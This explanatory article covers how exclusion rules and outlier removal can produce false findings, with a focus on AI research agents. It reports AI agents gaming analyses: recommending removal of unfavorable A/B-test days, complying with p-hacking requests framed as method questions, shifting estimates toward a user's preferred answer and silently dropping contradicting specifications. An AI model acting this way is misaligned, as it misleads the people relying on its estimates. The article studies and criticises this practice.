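# Fixing inclusion and exclusion criteria before AI research agents analyze empirical data

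## How the choice of cases can decide a result

Inclusion and exclusion criteria determine which observations, people, periods or studies an analysis includes. All empirical research has such criteria, whether or not anyone writes them down. An analyst who settles them after seeing the results can end up, often without noticing, with a finding that the full data would not support. Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models existed, but it matters more now because software has begun to make many of these choices.

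A research agent is a language model that can open files, search, write and run code, and report findings with little or no human help. Many of those now in use are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first such systems to 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025. In the typical session it describes, a researcher puts some datasets in a folder, starts the agent and asks a question, such as how a higher minimum wage affects employment. The agent inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and reports an estimate. It also decides which rows of data to keep, unless the instructions specify this.

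How freely an agent can choose cases depends on the task. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code and Codex reran published analyses from the accompanying data and code, which had already settled most of the choices. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), the same two agents had to devise their own test of whether immigration lowers public support for social policy. Researchers also use agents for literature reviews, where the cases to include or exclude are whole studies.

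*Coding agents in the social sciences* (Anthropic, 2026), by Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers, surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Twenty percent used a coding agent more than once a week, and 97% of those users had AI write code for analyzing quantitative data. The share of regular users was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists, and below 10% in public health, education and communication. These numbers are rough. The invitation offered access to Claude accounts, which probably drew people already curious about AI, and Anthropic sells the tool that most of the users named. But the question covered only command-line tools, so it missed people who use agents through desktop apps. The survey is also old for this field. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an estimate that annualized spending on AI coding applications of every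 kind rose from about $4.4 billion in 2025 to $34 billion by September 2026.

### Some terms, and one job programme

An observation is one unit of data, such as a person, a day, or a restaurant, and is usually one row in a table. The population is the whole group that the conclusion is about. The analytic sample is the rows or studies that remain after the analyst applies every criterion. An outlier is an observation that lies far from the others. There is no natural cut-off for "far", so someone has to choose one.

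A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. If there is no true effect, an analyst who fixed a single analysis beforehand will still get a significant result, called a false positive, about one time in twenty. A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate, so its observations are studies.

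Now suppose a job programme enrols 100 people. Sixty finish, and their yearly earnings rise by 2,000 dollars on average. Forty leave early and lose 500 dollars on average. Someone asks an agent how much participants gained. If a participant is anyone who enrolled, the answer is

(60 × 2,000 − 40 × 500) / 100 = 1,000 dollars.

If only people who finished count as participants, the mean gain is 2,000 dollars. Some definitions fall in between. Suppose ten of the people who left did so by the end of the first week, also with an average loss of 500 dollars, and the agent counts only people who stayed longer. Then 90 people remain, and their mean gain is about 1,167 dollars.

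These figures answer different questions, and each is arithmetically correct. A ministry deciding whether to pay for more places needs the figure for everyone who enrols, because it cannot know in advance who will finish. The figure for finishers describes a real group, though some of them might have done well without the programme. The difference becomes a problem when the question leaves "participant" undefined and there is a target to meet. If the funder renews the programme only when participants gain at least 1,500 dollars, the same earnings data can make the programme fail under one definition and pass under another.

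Checking that the code works will not catch a convenient definition of "participant". Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that using an agent rather than a chatbot removed almost all loud failures, where the script does not run or does not return every result, but only about half of the silent ones, where the script runs and returns a wrong value. A convenient definition is even harder to detect, because the value returned is right for the sample the code selected.

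### Three routes to a target

An agent can meet a target without changing any facts by redefining the sample, by dropping outliers, or by narrowing the set of studies.

The job programme was a case of redefining the sample. A sample can be redefined by people (those who enrolled or those who finished), by time (which weeks count) or by place (which sites or countries count). Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate this with the minimum wage. An agent considers teenagers and adults, sees a larger estimated response among teenagers, and reports on teenagers. Even if the agent describes the sample accurately and codes the test correctly, the p-value will generally not mean what it would have meant if someone had specified teenagers at the start.

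Dropping outliers removes rows with extreme values without changing the definition. Suppose that, among the same 100 people, five of the leavers lost 6,000 dollars each, while the other 35 gained a little, 10,000 dollars in total. The leavers still lose 500 dollars on average, and the overall mean is still 1,000. Removing the five as extreme values raises the mean to about 1,368 for the remaining 95. A rule that trimmed both ends might also have removed some of the most successful finishers, and the mean could then have risen much less, or fallen.

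Narrowing the set of studies can change a result just as narrowing the cases within one study can. Imagine five equally precise studies of programmes like this one, with average gains of 1,500, 1,200, 900, 300 and −400 dollars. Their combined average is 700 dollars. If the two weakest results come from studies with short follow-up, requiring at least twelve months of follow-up leaves three studies and raises the average to 1,200 dollars. Requiring long follow-up is reasonable, but someone might have thought of it only after seeing which studies it would remove.

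P-hacking is deliberately trying analyses until one is significant and reporting that one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) lists "which data to include" first among the choices open to an opportunistic researcher. The choice of data can also decide a result when the researcher is not being opportunistic.

### The garden of forking paths

The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explained why, borrowing their title from a story by Borges. They write *y* for the data, φ for all the choices an analyst makes (exclusion rules among them) and *T* for the resulting test statistic. The differences that matter are between three procedures:

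- *T*(*y*; φ): the analyst fixes φ before seeing the data, as in preregistration, a time-stamped plan written before the analysis.
- *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)): the analyst runs one test, but would have run a different one had the data come out differently.
- *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)): the analyst runs many tests and reports the best. This is "fishing".

Critics claim that researchers commonly choose an exclusion rule after seeing the data, then run a single test. Researchers hear this as an accusation of fishing and answer, truthfully, that they ran only one test. That doesn't resolve the problem, because a p-value depends on what would happen across all the datasets that might have turned up. If other data would have led the analyst to another exclusion rule, and that rule could also have produced a significant result, the chance of a false positive is higher than the stated 5%.

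One of Gelman and Loken's examples depends largely on which women and which days of the menstrual cycle a study included. Beall and Tracy reported in 2013 that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The study was supposed to include only women more than five days away from the onset of menstruation, but one sample kept 9 women, out of 24, who did not meet that criterion. The other sample had an age limit of 40 but included women up to 47. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days. Another paper in the same journal that year, on fertility and voting, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Gelman and Loken point out that if red shirts had been common in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have used the narrower comparison and honestly said they were following the literature. Beall and Tracy replied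 that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this but say it makes no difference, because one scientific hypothesis fits many statistical ones.

A researcher whose analysis would have been different with different data cannot claim that so extreme a result would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. The finding is then a lead for further work. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with researchers who accept that their analysis depended on the data and argue that a paper should report what its authors found. They also say that a few data-dependent choices do little harm when true effects and samples are large and measurement is precise.

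Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, sees little difference between choosing how to clean a dataset and choosing which comparison to run, though the cleaning choices might seem more innocent. This matters for agents because data cleaning is the kind of chore that people hand over.

This argument applies to AI agents as well as people. Gunsilius and colleagues argue that selection can happen without a deliberate search for a favorable result, because inspecting the data or revising an analysis after seeing its output is enough. When they asked four recent models for a compelling finding in simulated data with no true effects, the share of runs reporting a significant one ranged from 54% to 98%. Agents also make it faster and cheaper to try alternatives. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026),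 one agent's whole analysis, including 100 candidate models, took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A person has to spend an afternoon trying another definition of the sample, and often won't bother.

### Why the final report looks fine

A finished report shows the reader which analysis choices were made and a reason for each. Miao and colleagues tested how much reviewers can learn from this information. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including whether coffee is good for health, and collected 160 final analyses, which often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Reviewers then read a summary of each analysis, including its sample restrictions, and judged whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the analyses. In a subsample of 40, a majority of three human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical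 training passed 31, or 78%. The human reviewers did not agree with one another very well, so a pass is weak evidence that an analysis is good, but the pass rates are decent evidence that reviewers seldom find a serious error even in analyses that contradict each other.

The finding about beliefs has not held up so well. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration part of the experiment, they got a similar result with the older model, but in two newer models the assigned belief no longer biased the results in its favor. This matters for how easily someone can steer an agent, but it doesn't help a reviewer see the analyses that the agent considered and left out.

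### Legitimate and outcome-dependent exclusions

Analysts have to exclude some data, such as a reading of 400 degrees from a broken office sensor or a second record of the same person, because keeping it would make the result worse. An outcome-dependent exclusion, by contrast, follows a rule that the analyst chose after seeing how it changes the result. Either kind of exclusion can remove the same row, so telling them apart requires knowing when and why the analyst chose the rule.

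Meta uses an agent to help staff interpret A/B tests (randomized comparisons of two versions of a product). *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent traced an odd metric to double counting on days when experiment versions rotated. Correcting or excluding the data from those days would be sound whichever version came out ahead. But in other sessions, the agent recommended removing days because their readings were unfavorable.

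Excluding cases for a good reason can still bias the result. Suppose the agent analyzing the job programme gets a mean of 1,000 dollars, sees that this is below the target, and only then looks for duplicate records, starting with the people who lost money. It would not have looked if the mean had been 1,600 dollars. Even if every record it removes is a real duplicate, the result leans towards the target because any duplicates among the big earners are still in the file.

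A rule added after the analysis has begun can still be a good one. In a comment under Gelman's post, a statistician recalled tumour data that showed a strong effect of the day of the week on which the biopsy was done. The laboratory processed most samples the next day, but Friday's samples stayed in the freezer until Monday, and the extra time mattered. He had checked for such an effect without expecting one, and nobody would have written a rule about Fridays in advance. The extra freezer time is a reason to drop the Friday samples whatever the results are. An analyst who dropped them because they weakened the result would have no such reason, but could describe the exclusion in the same words in the final report.

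## What dropping outliers does to the rate of false findings

Suppose a researcher gives ten people a test. The five in the control group score 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the five who had a treatment score 5, 11, 12, 13 and 14. The treated mean is 11 and the control mean is 10. A t-test divides this gap by its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance if someone repeated the study many times. The standard error here is about 1.73, so *t* is 1 / 1.73, or about 0.58. The p-value also happens to be about 0.58, which is far from significant.

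Without the 5, the treated mean rises to 12.5 and the gap to 2.5. The remaining scores are also closer together, so the standard error falls to about 0.98. Together, these changes bring *t* to about 2.55 and *p* to about 0.04, so leaving out one person has made the effect significant.

Whether the 5 counts as an outlier depends on the rule. One common kind of rule uses the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, and another uses the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data.

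| Rule for removing a value | Calculation for the 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 standard deviations from its group's mean | (11 − 5) / 3.54 = 1.70 | stays |
| More than 2 standard deviations from the mean of all ten | (10.5 − 5) / 2.64 = 2.09 | goes |
| More than 3 standard deviations, by group or over all ten | 1.70 or 2.09 | stays |
| More than 1.5 interquartile ranges below its group's lower quartile | limit is 11 − 1.5 × 2 = 8 | goes |

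The result in the last row depends on how the quartiles are calculated. That row uses quartiles of 11 and 13, which R and Python's NumPy give by default. A common textbook method leaves out the median before halving the group, which gives quartiles of 8 and 13.5. The limit then drops to −0.25 and the 5 stays in. The first rule could not have removed any score, however extreme, because no value in a group of *n* can lie more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations from the group's mean, which is 1.79 for five people.

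Published studies are inconsistent in how they exclude outliers. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, reviewed how roughly 30 articles in one psychology journal treated unusual reaction times. Some researchers dropped the fastest 2.5% of responses, while others dropped anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Cutoffs for responses that were too slow ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and some researchers used other definitions. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one gave the better result.

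### Several tries at the same data

If there is no true effect, the chance that *k* independent tests at the usual threshold α = 0.05 all avoid a false positive is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − α)^*k*.

If each try is independent and has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% for three tries, 34% for eight and 64% for twenty. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* (Ulrich and Miller, 2020) gives the same figure for a researcher who runs up to eight experiments, each with new participants, and publishes only one that worked.

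Trying eight exclusion rules on one dataset raises the error rate less than that, because most of the rows are the same each time. If the full data give a p-value of 0.70, the data minus three rows will usually give a similar one. For example, dropping 5 of 100 rows at random leaves a mean that correlates at about 0.97 with the original mean. Removing outliers changes the result more than removing random rows does, but the tests still tend to agree. The formula therefore gives an upper limit for this kind of search, provided that each rule used alone has an error rate of 5%.

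Simmons and colleagues simulated how some common choices affect the rate of false positives. They drew 15,000 random samples, typically with two groups of 20 and no true difference, and counted how often at least one analysis in a set was significant. A researcher who could test either of two moderately correlated outcomes, or their average, got a false positive 9.5% of the time. With three experimental conditions and the option of dropping one, the rate was 12.6%. Combining these options with two others, collecting ten more people per group if the first test was not significant and controlling for gender, raised the rate to 60.7%. They did not simulate removing individual participants, and they note that such omissions may make their figures too low.

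They also used an experiment with real people to show how leaving out a whole condition can produce a false finding. In their first report, which described 20 students, they concluded that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger. The full report had 34 students, including some who had listened to a children's song and were not mentioned in the first report. The result also depended on controlling for the age of each student's father. Simmons and colleagues proposed that anyone who excludes observations should also report the result with those observations included. In the ten-person example, readers would then see both the 0.58 and the 0.04.

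Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated outlier removal in *Big little lies*. They generated two unrelated, normally distributed variables for 30 to 300 people and tested whether one predicted the other. If the first test was not significant, the simulated researcher tried other ways of removing outliers, chosen at random from a list of 12. Each method could apply to the predictor, the outcome or both, often with several cut-offs. Trying three methods raised the false-positive rate to about 15% in samples of 100, and trying all 12 raised it to almost 30%. Larger samples gave little or no protection.

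Stefan and Schönbrodt also looked at subgroups, which share fewer rows than two versions of a trimmed sample. A simulated researcher compared two groups, then repeated the comparison in each half of a random split, as one might do for men and women. One split raised the false-positive rate to slightly above 10%, and the rate climbed quickly with more splits. Sample size again had little effect on the rate.

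*The hazards of dealing with response time outliers* has a similar result for reaction times, where a choice among three methods doubled the rate of false positives and a choice among six tripled it. Here is how some of these simulations compare with the formula:

| What the simulated researcher could choose | Number of tests | Rate if independent | Simulated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes or their average | 3 | 14% | 9.5% |
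| Whole sample or either half of one split | 3 | 14% | slightly above 10% |
| Six treatments of reaction-time outliers | 6 | 26% | about 15% |
| Twelve outlier methods in a regression | at least 36 | 84% | almost 30% |

The gap is widest for the 12 outlier methods, as expected when dozens of tests use nearly the same rows. Still, a 30% false-positive rate is six times the nominal 5%.

Ulrich and Miller point out that trying several analyses also raises power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. If researchers test 1,000 hypotheses of which 100 are true, with 20% power and a 5% false positive rate, they get 20 true findings and 45 false ones, so 69% of their findings are false. If flexible analysis doubles both rates, they get 40 true findings and 90 false ones, and the false share is still 69%. Ulrich and Miller therefore argue that the scarcity of true effects does more to explain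 failed replications than p-hacking does.

Higher power offsets less of the increase in false findings when studies are already strong, because power cannot exceed 100%. With 80% power and a 5% error rate, the same 100 true and 900 false hypotheses give 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of findings are false. If outlier hunting triples the error rate to 15%, there are 135 false findings and at most 100 true ones, so at least 57% are false. Even in the weak studies, the number of false findings doubled.

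### Within conditions or across them

Some outlier rules raise the false-positive rate even when the analyst tries only one. In an experiment, an analyst can judge how extreme a value is relative to its own condition (the treated group, say) or to all the data. The table of rules for the 5 has an example of each. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher’s Hypothesis*, surveyed recent papers in a leading psychology journal and found that both practices were common. In his simulations, removing outliers within conditions caused unacceptable increases in false positives, but removing them across conditions did not.

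If a treatment does nothing, the labels "treated" and "control" are arbitrary. An outlier rule that ignores the labels removes the same rows however chance assigned them, so comparing the remaining rows is still fair. But suppose the rule is applied separately within each condition, and the treated group happens to have a slightly higher mean. Low treated scores are then farther from their group's mean than from the overall mean, and high treated scores are closer. The reverse is true in the control group. The rule therefore tends to remove low scores from the treated group and high scores from the control group, which widens the chance difference between them.

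In the ten-person example, though, only the rule applied across conditions drops the 5 and gives a significant result. This is consistent with André's finding, which is about how often a fixed rule gives a false positive over many datasets. But removing outliers across conditions doesn't protect against false positives if the analyst chose to do so after seeing both results.

Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, objected that André had considered only groups with identical distributions. He reused most of André's design but added a real difference between the groups, and in some runs gave one group four times the variance of the other. He ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of settings. Without outlier removal, the 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of studies, contained it 93% to 96% of the time. In one ordinary case, with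 normal data, equal variances and a sample size of 250, removing outliers with a cut-off of two standard deviations across conditions reduced this to 56% and made the estimated difference 18% too small. When a treatment raises scores, such a rule mostly removes high values from the treated group and low values from the control group, which moves the two means closer together.

Karch also found that removing outliers raised the false positive rate when the two means were equal but the variances were not. The increase was slight for normal data, but for some skewed data nearly every test gave a false positive, compared with 5% to 7% of the same tests without outlier removal. He recommends keeping outliers and using statistical methods that a few extreme values cannot sway. He does not object to removing values known to be wrong, such as reaction times too short to be humanly possible.

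Villanova (2023), in *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, defended removing outliers within conditions in one situation that André had not simulated, where removing them across conditions would make selection bias worse. In Villanova's view, the choice between the two methods depends on how the bad values probably got into the data.

I don't think any position in this exchange suits every dataset. Fixing a rule in advance prevents an analyst from choosing it because of the result it gives, but the rule can still be a bad one.

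### Finding the rows that matter most

An analyst who wants a particular result need not try standard outlier rules one by one. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, give a fast way to find a small set of rows whose removal would reverse a conclusion. They meant it as a check on how fragile a result is. Trying every possible set is hopeless even for small datasets. There are over a billion ways to drop 4 rows from 400, and at one second per analysis, testing them all would take more than 33 years. Their method avoids this as follows:

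1. Choose the change to look for, such as a change of sign, a loss of significance or a significant result in the opposite direction. Call the size of the change needed Δ.
2. Give each row *n* a weight *w*ₙ of 1. Dropping a row means setting its weight to 0.
3. Calculate an influence score ψₙ for each row, which is the rate at which the result changes as that row's weight changes. For most common methods, software can do this from the original analysis without refitting anything.
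4. Approximate the result after dropping rows by adding up their scores: new result ≈ old result + Σ(*w*ₙ − 1)ψₙ.
5. Sort the rows by score and drop those that push hardest against the desired change, until the predicted change exceeds Δ.
6. Run the real analysis once more without those rows, to check the prediction.

In the ten-person example, the treated row with the value 5 has a score of (5 − 11) / 5 = −1.2 for the gap between the means. The method therefore predicts that dropping this row will raise the gap by 1.2, but the true increase is 1.5. The approximation is this rough because one row is a fifth of the treated group, and it improves as the share of dropped rows shrinks.

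Broderick and colleagues tried the method on a randomized trial of small loans in Mexico, with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect of access to loans on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks (adjusted for local prices), with a standard error of 5.88, so it was not significant. Dropping one household, which had a score of 4.95, changed the estimate to +0.40. Flipping the sign of an estimate so close to zero is not very impressive, but dropping 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, produced a significant gain of 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55. Calculating all the scores took a fraction of a second.

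Some of the findings that Broderick and colleagues examined were less fragile and still held after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed. Fragility depends mainly on how small the effect is relative to the noise, so it can occur in a large, clean dataset with a correct model, and trimming outliers does not reliably fix it. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding fragile results and suggest treating them as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population.

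### A search that takes seconds

Stefan and Schönbrodt chose their settings on the assumption that researchers do not automate the search and know only a few outlier methods. A research agent can automate the search and code any of the 39 outlier techniques they cite from an earlier review, so its rate of false findings could exceed their 30%. Gunsilius and colleagues also found high rates when agents analyzed data with no real effect, which suggests that figures for human researchers are a poor guide to agents.

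An agent could go much further with the method of Broderick and colleagues. Suppose 10,000 people are split into two equal groups, with normally distributed scores, no true difference, and an estimated gap of exactly zero. By their approximation, dropping the 100 rows whose removal shifts the estimate most in the agent's chosen direction moves it by about 2.7 standard errors, which is enough for significance. With 1,000 people, dropping ten rows chosen the same way moves the estimate by about 0.8 standard errors and raises the false-positive rate from 5% to roughly 26%. For a fixed percentage of dropped rows, significance is easier to reach in a larger sample, because the standard error shrinks and the possible shift does not.

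Counting the agent's tests would understate the false-positive rate, because the sorting step in effect compares an enormous number of possible samples. The search needs only two analyses, one of the full data and one of the reduced data, and the formula for two independent tries gives a false-positive rate under 10%.

The agent would still need a reason for dropping those rows. It could look for something they share, such as very high profits or a particular district, and write an exclusion rule based on it. Sometimes no plausible rule will fit. But looking for influential observations is a normal part of checking a regression, and an agent might drop any it finds as part of cleaning the data.

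*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same calculation to gene-expression data, to estimate the smallest share of observations whose removal would flip a result's sign or erase its statistical significance. A reviewer could run it on an agent's dataset to see whether the rows the agent excluded are among the most influential. To make this possible, the agent has to provide the data from before any exclusions.

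## Requests to justify an exclusion: Meta's A/B testing agent and a test of Claude Code and Codex

Users sometimes ask an agent to justify an exclusion that would give them the result they want. Meta staff use an agent to interpret A/B tests, and one user told it that an experiment would be significant without a certain date and asked for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". Another prompt asked whether the treatment was significant in any seven-day period. Daley and colleagues, who built the agent, report that prompts like these occasionally succeeded.

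### Correct numbers for the wrong days

Meta designed the agent so that the language model could not invent results. The model picks the procedures and their order, and fixed code computes every figure. When someone asks how an experiment is going, this happens:

1. The model loads a set of written instructions for the task. Meta has 97 of these.
2. It looks up which dates have data and requests results for those dates.
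3. The software tools reject any date outside the experiment's lifetime and skip any date that Meta's experiment platform has excluded.
4. Fixed code calculates the results, and the model also retrieves a check on the experiment's health.
5. A template blocks the report if a section is empty or if a table or figure does not trace back to a tool's output.

The third step applies an exclusion rule that does not depend on what the user hopes to find. But nothing in the published design stops the model from requesting fewer dates than the platform allows. If it leaves out a day with bad results, the code will return the correct answer for the remaining days, and the report can still pass every check in the template.

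Suppose a test runs for 14 days with equal traffic and shows an average gain of 0.6 sign-ups per thousand visitors. If each day's estimate has a standard error of 1.4, the standard error of the average is 1.4/√14, or about 0.37, and the p-value is 0.11. On the worst day, the treatment got 2.2 fewer sign-ups per thousand visitors than the control. Without that day, the average gain is (14 × 0.6 + 2.2) / 13, or about 0.82, and the p-value is 0.04. Even if nothing went wrong, chance alone would put at least one of the 14 days that far below the average in more than a quarter of such tests.

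If an experimenter always dropped the worst of 14 days, about 6% of changes with no effect would look like significant improvements, compared with 2.5% if all the days stayed in. Looking for a significant result in any seven-day period raises the false-positive rate further. A 28-day test contains 22 such periods. Checking just the four that cover the whole test without overlapping gives a false-positive rate of 18.5%, counting significant results in either direction. Checking all 22 gives a higher rate, but no more than 68%, the rate for 22 independent checks.

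In these prompts, the user was already looking for a favorable period or had picked out a date to remove. In "a number of sessions", the agent itself recommended removing unfavorable days. Daley and colleagues compare this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. They don't give the number of these sessions or their share of the total, so the behavior could be rare or fairly common. The case shows little more than that it happens in real work, where people have products to launch.

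Excluding a date is sometimes justified, for instance when the servers failed that day. But a fair check would cover every date, not just the one the user wants to remove, as with the duplicate records in the job programme.

Meta now audits completed sessions, looking for searches across metrics or time periods for a significant result, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments that someone extended after seeing the results. The audit covers both the user's requests and the analyses the agent proposed, so it can catch searches that don't appear in the final report. Daley and colleagues do not report how many problems it has found or how many it misses. The audit also takes place after the session, when the experimenter already has the results.

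They pair the audit with a rule about launch decisions. People can look anywhere in the data when debugging, but they should base a decision to launch on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment began. This resolves the seven-day question, because a test planned for 28 days has to be judged on 28 days. The rule is less clear about the single date, since fixing the duration at 14 days does not settle which of those days someone may later exclude. The plan would also need a list of acceptable reasons for excluding a day, such as a server failure or double counting.

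### The same request in different words

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested how two widely used agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.2-Codex), respond to pressure for a significant result. The agents analyzed data from four published studies that had found little or no effect. Each agent received each of eight prompts ten times per study, for a total of 640 sessions.

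Published null results give the experiment a baseline, though that baseline may be wrong. The data are the same under every prompt, so if the estimates grow under one prompt, the agent's choices must be the cause.

Claude Code and Codex both refused when a prompt openly asked for a statistically significant result, but complied when a prompt presented the search for one as a legitimate way of reporting uncertainty. Daley and colleagues cite this finding alongside the request for valid reasons to remove a date, which also presents a demand for a result as a question about method.

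The second kind of request is hard to refuse because it is close to good practice. Careful researchers run many specifications (complete sets of analysis choices) and report the whole range of results to show how much an estimate moves under other reasonable choices. Someone hunting for a significant result also runs many specifications but reports only the most favorable result. The agent can't know which the user will do, and refusing all such requests would turn away people doing a normal robustness check.

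So a refusal mostly stops people who say outright that they want to p-hack, and does little to stop a user who believes the bad Tuesday was unusual and asks for help explaining why. Under a fixed exclusion rule, whether Tuesday is excluded doesn't depend on how the user phrases the question.

Refusals can also vary from run to run, and a user who gets one can start another session. Each combination of agent, study and prompt had ten runs. Even if an agent refused in all ten, it could still comply up to 31% of the time, by the usual 95% interval. If it refused in all 40 runs of a prompt across the four studies, the limit would be about 9%.

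### Which of these choices change the sample

An agent searching through specifications can change the control variables, the form of the model or the method for calculating standard errors while keeping the same sample. It can also change which people, places or periods the sample includes. Adding a control variable sometimes changes the sample too, because most statistical software drops any row with a missing value in a variable that the model uses. A control for income, for example, can remove everyone who declined to state theirs. A reader who sees the new control may not notice that the sample has shrunk.

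A regression discontinuity design estimates the effect of something that people receive on one side of a cut-off. Suppose pupils who score 60 or more in an exam get a scholarship. Pupils who score 59 and 60 are probably very similar, so a difference in their later earnings may be due to the scholarship. Few pupils score that close to the cut-off, so the analyst has to decide how far from 60 to go, and excludes everyone outside that distance. The distance is called the bandwidth, and it is the main sample choice in this design, although it looks like a technical setting.

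Now suppose the scholarship has no effect, but each extra exam point goes with an extra 200 dollars of yearly earnings. Earnings have a standard deviation of 5,000 dollars, and there are 25 pupils per exam point. Comparing mean earnings on the two sides would give, on average:

| Bandwidth | Pupils included | Gap in yearly earnings | Standard error | Gap / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 100 | $400 | $1,000 | 0.4 |
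| 5 points | 250 | $1,000 | $632 | 1.6 |
| 10 points | 500 | $2,000 | $447 | 4.5 |

A ratio of about 2 is significant, so an analyst who widened the bandwidth far enough would find an effect that does not exist. Researchers normally fit a line on each side of the cut-off to remove this kind of trend. This helps a lot, but the estimate can still depend on the bandwidth when the true relationship is curved, and it changes by chance as pupils enter and leave the sample. A narrow bandwidth compares more similar pupils and a wide one gives a more precise estimate, so an agent asked to justify either could do so without saying anything false.

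An analyst can commit beforehand to a published formula for calculating a bandwidth from the data. A randomized experiment leaves the analyst fewer choices because participants are assigned to groups at random, although someone can still remove participants afterwards. The exclusions to fix in advance therefore depend on the design, and a general instruction not to p-hack doesn't specify them.

### Stating a preferred answer

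A prompt can shift the result without asking for anything improper. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models simulated price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. One prompt asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. Another began, "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and a third said the user wanted to show that they did not. Most models answered each prompt 30 times. The study also used a second version of the data, relabeled as retail stores, and collected 2,160 responses in total.

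The data were simulated, so the true effects were known. The merger eventually raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, and had no effect in oncology, orthopedics or pediatrics. The eventual average increase was about 4.2% across all six departments and about 8.3% across the three affected ones. The increases took up to two years to build, so one standard method gave an average of only 1.8% over the whole period after the merger. Someone who wanted to show no effect could analyze only the three unaffected departments, or cut off the data soon after the merger.

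Allen and Peterson measured accuracy with the neutral prompt, then calculated the fraction by which each model's estimate fell when the user wanted to show no increase. If the estimate fell from 2% to 0.5%, the score would be (2 − 0.5) / 2, or 0.75. The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often had the highest scores. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much smaller estimates when the user hoped for no effect. The retail data showed the same pattern.

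One explanation Allen and Peterson offer is that a better analyst knows more defensible ways to do an analysis to choose from. Another is that a more capable AI model is better at guessing what the user would like to hear. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations or show how much of the movement in the estimates came from changes to the sample. Allen and Peterson recorded estimates for each department and three features of the method, such as whether the statistical model allowed for a delayed effect, but not whether the agent had dropped any departments or months.

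Another reason for caution is that the score divides by the neutral estimate, which should be close to zero in the three departments with no effect, so a small change there can shift the score a lot. A model's estimates can also be stable but wrong. Newer models may also behave differently, as two of them did when Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with assigned beliefs.

One could also fairly ask whether it is wrong for a model to try to show what it was told to show. Allen and Peterson answer that the model could present the findings sympathetically or suggest further analyses, as long as its estimate stayed the same. This seems right when someone will rely on the estimate. Users who want advocacy can ask for it, but they should not treat the result as a measurement.

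The economist Scott Cunningham found a similar effect with 300 Claude agents that estimated how the minimum wage affects employment. Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a guide to his newsletter, summarizes the experiment. Agents nudged towards finding a negative effect changed the statistical model and the way they measured the wage increase. They also lengthened the study period so that it included increases in the federal minimum wage. Lengthening the period adds observations and can make the answer apply to a different population, though a reader might well mistake it for thoroughness.

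The agents quietly abandoned specifications that contradicted the sign they had been nudged towards. The finished analysis would not show this, but Cunningham found the discarded specifications in the log that Claude Code keeps of each session. An outside researcher could ask for these logs and examine them much as Meta examines its own sessions.

### When nobody asks for a result

Cunningham had earlier collected all 651 papers from Autonomous Policy Evaluation, a project at the University of Zurich, and sent them to an OpenAI model for classification. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, describes the project as an open platform where agents write empirical papers on economic policy and enter them in a tournament. Cunningham calls the papers "fully automated with no human guidance" in his introduction, reprinted in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026).

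He concluded that the agents had p-hacked, but retracted the claim three days later, on 30 March 2026. His evidence was a spike in results with a *t* of exactly 2, just past the usual threshold for significance. But he had calculated *t* by dividing rounded estimates by rounded standard errors. An estimate printed as 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02 gives exactly 2, although the unrounded figures could give anything from 1.4 to 3.0. Personal Learnings reports that removing the exact 2s lowered his measure of bunching from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 means no bunching.

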